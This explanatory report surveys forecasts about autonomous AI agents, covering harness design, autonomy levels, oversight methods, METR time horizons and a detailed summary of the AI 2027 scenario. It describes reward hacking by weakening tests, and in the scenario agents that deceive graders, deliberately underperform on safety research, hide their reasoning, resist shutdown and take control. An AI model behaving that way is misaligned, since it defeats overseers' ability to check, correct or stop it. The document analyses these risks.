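# Forecasts for autonomous AI agents: productivity, replication, influence and human oversight

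## AI agents, autonomy and what the forecasts are about

An AI agent is a language model that developers have given tools and run in a loop, so that it acts towards a goal rather than only answering. A chatbot asked about a broken program gives advice, while an agent built on the same model can open the program's files, change them, run the program and try again. Software companies, AI laboratories and other firms now give agents long tasks with little supervision, and forecasters disagree about where this will lead. Some expect productivity to rise gradually while people stay in control. Others expect agents to automate AI research within a few years, to copy themselves onto computers that nobody has assigned to them, or to slowly displace people from economic and government decisions.

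There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to software that can make plans suited to its circumstances in an environment that is not fully predictable. Anthropic also distinguishes agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, in which a programmer has set the order of steps in advance. Because nobody can tell from an agent's code what it will do, agents are harder to supervise than ordinary software.

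### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called a harness or scaffolding, lets it use tools. This software lists the available tools in the model's input, finds any tool request in the model's output, carries it out and adds the result to the text the model processes next.

Anthropic's guide for developers illustrates this loop with the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are short pieces of code that check whether auth.ts, a program file, behaves as it should. The model first requests a run of the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. The model then requests the contents of the file and of its tests. On the third pass it requests a change to the file and a second run of the tests, and all three succeed. Its fourth output reports the repair and contains no tool request, so the loop ends. A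 developer can cap the number of passes or the money spent, and a cap of two passes would have stopped this job before the edit.

Passing tests are evidence, but not proof, that a repair is good. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well without achieving what its developers intended. For example, an agent with permission to edit the test file could make the tests pass by weakening them.

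Everything in a session (instructions, file contents, results) accumulates in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. When the window fills, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the session. Developers therefore keep lasting rules in a separate file that the harness includes with every request. Some harnesses also save notes from one session for use in the next.

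Several agents can share a job. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a lead agent splits a literature review among subagents that work in parallel. In Anthropic's harness, each subagent has its own context window and returns only its final answer. This saves space in the lead agent's context window, but the lead agent doesn't receive the steps behind the answer. Errors can pass from one agent to the next, and agents that run on the same model may all fail in the same way. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how often this happens in deployed systems.

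### What an agent can do, what it may do, and how widely people use it

In the repair of auth.ts, the model's capability determines whether it can find the fault, and its permissions determine whether it can change the file without asking and then send the new version to customers. Autonomy here means permission, that is, how much an agent may do before a person approves, checks or stops it. Deployment means how many organisations run such agents, and on which systems.

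Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is and need not increase its autonomy as it becomes more capable. They keep the model, the tools and the request (help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same and vary only the user's role. An operator plans the work and opens the sources, while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and can pause it, but may have no means of taking over. An approver hears from the agent only about consequential steps, and an observer watches and can do little more than trigger an emergency shutdown. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. For example, an agent that runs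 all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator is highly autonomous, even though it can do very little.

A version of this distinction already exists at ExxonMobil, where Zheng, Dong and colleagues rate each agent twice in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). The capability rating sets a ceiling. Reviewers then choose an allowed level at or below it, based on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it, and who is accountable for it. They compare this with employees who are fully able to do a task but still need a signature first. The framework describes how one company intends to assign permission, which is weaker evidence than a record of how staff behave once an agent has become useful.

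Mitchell and colleagues focus more on how much control people give up. They argue that risk grows as this increases, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. But their threshold for full autonomy is unclear. Their scale puts any model that "creates & executes new code" at the top level, which would include an ordinary coding agent, while their argument is about systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". The agent that repaired auth.ts may or may not meet the second criterion, depending on what its settings permit.

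Existing measures do not yet reflect this distinction. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds no standard way of classifying degrees of autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. But an agent's permissions can change while the model stays the same. In February 2026, Anthropic described its coding agent, Claude Code, as requiring a person's approval for each action by default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions start in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

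Where agents are deployed matters, as well as how many there are. Bengio and colleagues emphasize how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the agent can reach, and which actions it is authorized to take. They add that outsiders see little of the systems that AI companies use internally. A single capable agent with broad access inside one laboratory could therefore matter a great deal for safety without appearing in any survey of adoption.

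### Four effects that the forecasts concern

Sector productivity is an industry's output relative to its inputs. Economists usually measure gains from technology by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. An engineer who finishes a repair in half the time raises productivity only if the saved time is used to produce something of value.

Forecasters worry about replication in which an agent gets more copies of itself running without permission from the people responsible for it. This doesn't include a company starting a thousand copies of its own agent, which is increased use of a product. An unauthorised copy needs access to a model, computers to run on and a way to pay for them.

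AI systems gain influence when they make a growing share of decisions about money, work, information and government, so that people's choices count for less. Oversight fails when the people responsible for an agent cannot know what it is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time.

Any of the four could happen alone. Productivity could rise for years while engineers read every change before it takes effect. A stolen model could copy itself across rented servers without achieving anything else or showing up in economic statistics. Agents could gain influence through authorised decisions alone, as banks, ministries and employers find their recommendations usually good enough to accept. Oversight could fail at a company where nobody reads the logs, even if the agent does no harm. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems act to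 undermine human control, and passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance on AI. They say the active kind requires sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity.

These effects can also affect one another. If agents make a firm more productive, its competitors have a reason to give their own agents more permissions, and Bengio and colleagues expect pressure to cut safeguards that are slow or expensive. Supervisors with more actions to check can give each one less attention, so they are more likely to miss an unauthorised copy of an agent. Copies that earn money could buy computing power and, eventually, influence. Officials who depend on agents for advice may find it harder to restrict them. However, a visible failure may lead firms to withdraw permissions and lose some of the productivity gain.

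### Forms of oversight

Approval takes place before an agent acts. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user must approve each file edit and command, and developers can also add automatic checks that reject a request before it runs. According to Anthropic, the model typically responds to a rejection by trying another approach or reporting that it could not proceed, so a rejection blocks one action, but the model may still pursue the same goal. Approval requires more of the user's attention as the number of steps grows.

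Monitoring takes place while the agent works. A person may watch the output, or software may look for dangerous actions and raise an alarm. Anthropic argues in its study of autonomy that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. That is reasonable for an hour-long task with an attentive user watching, but less reassuring for an agent that does damage in seconds or for hundreds of agents running at once.

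People review an agent's work afterwards, using the result and the record of what it did. Claude Code writes each message and tool use to a file, which lets a reviewer reconstruct the agent's actions. Reviewing only the result takes less effort but would miss a test the agent had weakened.

The power to stop an agent or reverse its actions supports the other three, because noticing a problem helps little if nobody can act on it. A Claude Code user can interrupt the agent with a key press and restore earlier versions of files, but cannot restore remote systems such as databases this way. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that designers decide whether an action needs approval, but whether it can be undone depends on the action itself. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's saved change, which a programmer can roll back, with a command to an industrial chemical process.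 Approval in advance matters most for the chemical process, because stopping the agent later would not undo the command.

### The time horizon and its limits

Much of the argument about capability uses a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. The time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve, for a task of human length t and an agent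 with horizon h, is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, whatever the value of β. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). The 2025 paper found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. On that curve an agent with a five-hour horizon completes a one-hour task four times in five.

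A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code may finish a task rated at two hours much faster.

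METR (2026), in a note by one of the original paper's main authors, warns against treating the numbers as precise. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The suite is also running out of hard problems. It has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to an analysis of the modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

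A horizon is also a poor guide to what a firm can delegate. Some work needs success rates of 98% or more, but METR would need around 300 varied tasks in each band of length to measure a 99% horizon. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, while much paid work is vague, depends on other people and can't be scored automatically. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks. Extrapolating to projects of several months is harder still, because people normally do such projects together and none of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person.

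### Forecasts, scenarios and conditional models

A forecast in the strict sense gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a set date, such as a 30% chance that some system passes a stated test by the end of 2028. One outcome cannot refute such a forecast, but a series of forecasts can be scored. The Brier score, where lower is better, averages (p − x)² over many questions, where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

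A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. The detail makes the mechanism easy to examine but the whole scenario less likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, all five occur about 33% of the time. A forecaster may consider a scenario plausible, or even the most likely path, without expecting it to happen exactly as written. A missed date is therefore evidence against the scenario's timing, but the mechanism may still be right.

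A conditional model computes what follows if its assumptions hold. METR's note gives an example from AI Futures, a group that models when AI will automate coding. One parameter in its model governs how the time needed for each successive doubling of the time horizon changes, and changing that parameter alone moves the predicted date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Simple arithmetic shows why such models are so sensitive. If the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings add up to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. If each takes 20% less time, the total is 30 months, and if the doubling time stays constant, the horizon never becomes infinite. The calculation is sound in every case, so the dispute is over the parameter, on which there is little data, according to METR's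 note.

This report examines the disagreement through eight cases. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which agents automate AI research, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption will be slow and under human control. Economists have modelled how much agents could raise output, and other researchers have measured how coding agents affected software development and how people supervise agents in everyday use. The sixth case, the use of agents inside AI companies, includes a risk assessment by METR and a real break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The last two cases are scenarios of rogue replication, in which agents copy and fund themselves, and gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence without a takeover.

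## AI 2027: agents that automate AI research

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which agents take over AI research within a few months and the people responsible for them can no longer check their work. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and his co-authors, including the forecaster Eli Lifland, wrote the scenario one period at a time and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Its central mechanism is a feedback loop in which agents speed up the research that produces better agents. Much of the dispute about the forecast is over how strong that loop is and when it begins.

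### From unreliable agents to automated research

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI industry. In mid-2025 the agents on the market can order a takeaway or add up a spreadsheet, but they fail often enough that few people use them regularly. Coding agents are more useful and sometimes save days of work. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, because faster research would keep it ahead of its American competitors and of DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company.

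In AI 2027, a model named Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster by early 2026. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it is lower than the speed-up for programming alone. It leaves out growth in computing power, which AI 2027 estimates accounts for about half of AI progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

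| Date in the scenario | System | Multiplier | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Staff who give it small, well-defined jobs |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Researchers, each managing a team of agents |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | People, with help from copies of Agent-2 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | People who struggle to keep up with the results |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Copies of Agent-3, which report to people |

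AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as a superhuman coder, a system that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That is nominally 1.5 million coders, but research goes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing time and each extra programmer adds less than the one before.

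Human researchers still contribute "research taste", the ability to choose questions and experiments worth pursuing. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 in this skill too, by giving large groups of copies open research problems and scoring the results. In June 2027, removing the human staff would still slow research by half. By September, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. AI 2027 dates superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, to December 2027. The scenario's pace after automation begins is roughly a median guess, and AI 2027 considers a pace up to five times slower or faster plausible.

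AI 2027 doesn't assume that such speeds last. If ordinary research would halve the cost of training a given model every year for five to ten years before reaching its limits, then with a multiplier of 100 the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and the research would reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

### Where oversight fails

Human oversight weakens in stages. In April 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain has Agent-2 help them, although Agent-2 understands less than Agent-3. Agent-3 also reasons in "neuralese", passing intermediate results through its network as long lists of numbers instead of written words, so researchers can no longer follow its reasoning by reading it. AI 2027 expected this technique to become worthwhile by April 2027, though to its authors' knowledge no leading company used it in its best models at the time of writing.

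AI 2027 attributes the agents' bad motives to their training. OpenBrain rewards its models mainly for succeeding at hard tasks and only a little for honesty, and outside areas such as mathematics and coding, its training process can't distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest. A model that flatters its graders can therefore score higher than a candid one. This training leaves Agent-3 dishonest but not hostile. After much more of it, Agent-4 seeks to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it works against the company to do so. AI 2027 presents this as one specific hypothesis and notes that researchers have no consensus about what goals such systems would have.

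OpenBrain notices signs that Agent-4 is working against it. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as would be expected if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that research badly. Probes, which are detectors that researchers train on a model's internal activity, flag thoughts of deception and takeover. But the probes also raise false alarms, and no single finding is conclusive. DeepCent, which received Agent-2 after Chinese government spies and hackers stole it in February, is two months behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 now runs much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its computer security. After an employee leaks the safety team's memo to the press, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

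OpenBrain can still stop the agent in October 2027, but its leaders lack evidence strong enough to justify giving up their lead. The failure therefore depends on several conditions that need not occur together. The most important is that the systems that first automate AI research no longer reason in mostly faithful English. AI 2027 concedes that if they still did, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. A two-year lead would also change the decision, because the company could then act on weak evidence without giving up its lead.

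### The two endings

In the race ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick retraining makes the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's, and officials give Agent-5 more and more authority because its advice is excellent. AI 2027 intentionally leaves out any ability to talk anyone into anything, and argues that the plot would work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. The American and Chinese systems later negotiate a joint successor that serves neither country, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

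In the slowdown ending, the committee chooses caution. OpenBrain restricts the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, which makes it harder for them to coordinate, and brings in outside experts to examine the system. According to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. It then builds more transparent successors, and people stay in charge. *AI 2027* presents this ending as the most likely route to human control from the same starting point, and does not recommend either ending as a plan.

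### METR's time horizons and what they imply

AI 2027 bases its forecast of a superhuman coder in March 2027 largely on METR's time horizon. It cites METR's finding that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onward. If the trend kept speeding up, agents could by March 2027 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years.

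| Model | Release or test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a March correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The other two come from METR's tracker and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The last row is only a lower bound, so it provides little evidence about whether growth has since sped up or slowed.

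Estimates of the doubling time differ mostly because they cover different periods. METR's January estimates were 89 days for the period since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the table shows about 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months. Anyone who expects a doubling time of seven months from now on is implicitly treating the faster growth since 2024 as temporary.

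A simple extrapolation shows how much the doubling time matters. A work year is about 2,000 hours, which is 167 times the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, or about 7.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, the 50% horizon reaches a work year after about 30 months, in August 2028. At seven months, it takes about 52 months, until June 2030. This is an illustration, not the model in AI 2027, and it uses the easier standard of 50% success. If 80% horizons are still about five times shorter, as METR found in 2025, they need another 2.3 doublings to reach a work year, which moves the two dates to about May 2029 and October 2031.

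With a constant doubling time of four months, the 50% horizon in March 2027 would be about 114 hours, or nearly three working weeks, far short of the years-long tasks in the scenario. The scenario's date therefore depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. AI 2027 predicts this partly because AI would by then be accelerating AI research, so its use of the trend already assumes some of the feedback that the trend is supposed to help predict.

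### The authors' medians and how they changed

Lifland told AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, the team thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. A forecast with a long tail can peak in 2027 and still put more than half its probability on later years. Co-author Scott Alexander subtitled Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

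The original timelines model extended METR's trend, then added time for the gaps between METR's tasks and real engineering work. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland's median was 2030 because he allowed for errors in the model. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected the milestone to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Revisions in July 2025 pushed the median back by a year and a half. On 22 November 2025, the AI 2027 team added a note to the scenario's opening, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". News coverage continued to confuse the most likely year with the medians, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tried again to correct this in January.

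Their newer model forecasts a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Around the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings his date forward by about six months, and it reflects his judgement of one model more than any new measurement of the threshold.

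In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again and reduced its dependence on METR's measure, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder requires, or whether any finite one would be enough. It added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simplified version of the second method, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at regular intervals. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift of an automated coder and d the doubling time, the remaining time is

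T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. These give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in roughly May 2028.

The formula is very sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo takes 1.04 from a METR study of developers and treats it as something like a lower bound, since METR believes the study understated the benefit. With 1.04 and the other values unchanged, the formula gives about 44 months, or the spring of 2030. The doubling time comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, at 1.25 for a model released in September 2025 and 4 for one in use by the following spring. The first figure is a median for staff chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the apparent growth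 may come from the change of method. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is longer than the surveys imply, partly because he defers to colleagues who believe growth is slower.

All three methods give similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging, but they admit that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

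Since August the forecasts have also been explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowing AI down would not prove them wrong. The group now wants such a slowdown and proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported.

### How the predictions have held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compared actual progress on each measure with its own predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted. If everything continued at that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario fits into 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project expected it to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

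Individual results varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the scenario's website, which contained an error. Counting every prediction equally would raise the average to 75%, but seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, and the authors did not want those to dominate.

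They also gave OpenBrain too large a lead. Its rivals are three to nine months behind in the scenario, but the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. This makes the October 2027 decision harder, because a company with several rivals a month behind has even less time to investigate a suspicious model.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. Part of the increase came from dropping older predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly. The group also judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 mostly wrong, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects. In both rounds the forecasters graded themselves on measures they had chosen.

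Critics have argued that the average hides a failure on the most important measure, uplift in AI research, which drives the feedback loop. An article on the blog Second Thoughts reported that this uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure describes how fast uplift grew, not its level, and that a change in their estimate of the starting point had distorted it. The AI Futures Project explains that they had set uplift in early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

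To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the authors estimated uplift at 1.30 in April 2025 and predicted it would reach 1.60 ten months later, but then estimated the later value at only 1.35. From the original starting estimate, uplift has grown by 0.05 instead of 0.30, which is 17% of the predicted pace. But if the true starting value was 1.05, uplift grew by the full 0.30. In his reply, Lifland described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean 83% of the predicted pace. That can't be right, because he goes on to explain why the number is so low.

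It is fair to say that AI was helping researchers much less than AI 2027 had assumed, and that by late 2025 the uplift had reached about the level assumed for the start of the scenario. That does not mean uplift grew at a sixth of the expected rate. Lifland acknowledges that the shortfall matters, but points out that uplift, unlike the other measures, is an educated guess because nobody can observe it directly.

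### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

AI laboratories have begun to publish figures on automated research. Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. By this index, its Claude models led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security (September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

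If agents did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Agents also help with work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be higher, but faulty output and waits for computing time would lower it. In *AI 2027*, research uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. There is little evidence from outside the companies. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, studied contributions to the code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, up to June 2026 and found signs of growing uplift. It used language models to estimate how long an unaided engineer would have needed, and it does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

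Even a large uplift need not lead to the explosive growth in the scenario. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether the loop sustains itself, and a simplified calculation shows how progress could either speed up or slow down. Suppose that AI does all the research and that every doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. Suppose also that each doubling requires k times as much research as the last, because the easier discoveries come first. If k is 1.6, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If k is 2.5, each takes 25% longer, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. A shortage of computing power for experiments has the same effect as a higher k, because additional AI researchers have to wait for the same chips.

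Neither laboratory's figure measures k. Anthropic's index could rise to 100% even if the loop fades out, and the loop could be about to accelerate when the index is at 26%.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam criticises the scenario by arguing that the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks has been flat. That is evidence against a strong feedback loop already being under way, because the scenario needs each generation of models to be clearly better at research than the last. It is weaker evidence about 2027 or 2028, since it comes from one company's tests and research ability might improve late, after coding. The AI Futures Project's August update mentions preliminary results that point the other way, in which the evaluator P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those tests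 covered only tasks with verifiable answers, whereas researchers deciding what to study next often have to wait months to learn whether they chose well.

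## AI as Normal Technology: slow adoption under human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had profound effects but spread gradually. The essay is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. The prediction is their median expectation, and they attach no probabilities to it.

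In *AI 2027*, nearly everything depends on what happens inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms arise mainly when people use AI, so a laboratory could make sudden progress without suddenly affecting the rest of the economy.

### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its economic effects into four stages. The coding examples below come from a World Bank talk by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

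| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Scarce computing power and neglect of unfashionable ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | The need to learn from real use, where errors are costly |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use a product | Individuals creating simple apps | The time it takes to change habits and learn the risks |
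| Diffusion | Organisations, norms and laws adapt | Extreme personalisation of software | Reorganisation, regulation and collective decisions |

Their argument depends least on the first limit. Even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast, the other three stages would still take time.

Products improve slowly where developers can't simulate the real world. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more conditions and collect more data. Their development has taken over two decades because every round puts people at risk. Office work is less dangerous, but much of what employees know is unwritten, so an agent may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

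A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why testing takes so long in medicine. The software company Epic built the model, and it looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions had partly depended on doctors who had already recognised the illness.

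Many people can adopt a product without using it much. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The gain is small because people used AI for so few of their working hours. Both ends of the range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it (0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%, and 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%).

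The last stage is the hardest to predict because nobody can complete it alone. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

### Why benchmark scores say little about usefulness at work

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is very little evidence of whether it could do a lawyer's job. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which a language model can retrieve from its training data, while much of a lawyer's work involves strategy, on which competent people disagree. Benchmarks need answers that a computer can score, so they tend to omit the tasks whose automation would change a profession most. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer studies in which professionals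 test a finished product in realistic conditions. By early 2025, such studies generally showed modest benefits, with AI helping people more often than replacing them.

Even an accurate agent may be too unreliable to use. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts. One always succeeds at four kinds of task and always fails at a fifth, so a manager can give the fifth to a person. The other fails at random, so someone has to check everything it does. Because accuracy scores don't capture this difference, Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors proposed in February 2026 that developers measure reliability separately, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026).

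Time horizons have grown since then, which weakens the claim that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. But METR's tasks are also mostly easy to score, so this growth doesn't establish whether firms can use the agents.

### The electrification of factories

The main historical comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* is the replacement of steam by electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a driveshaft, with the machines packed around the shaft and driven by belts. Owners who merely swapped the steam engine for an electric motor gained little, as the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of production. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this shift to between 1880 and 1930 and considers the higher output from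 the same labour and capital more important than the energy saved.

The economic historian Paul David (1990) used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. He reported that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, and suggested that observers in 1900 might have seen dynamos (electric generators) "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Narayanan and Kapoor extend the lag to nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories also needed different hiring, training and management, which their owners had to work out by experiment.

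David (1989) warned against taking the comparison between dynamos and computers too literally. A firm that adopts an AI agent doesn't need to build power lines or a new factory, because its staff already have computers and internet connections. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now release new capabilities to everyone at once, though they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. Electrification is good evidence that a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity, but not that AI will take as long.

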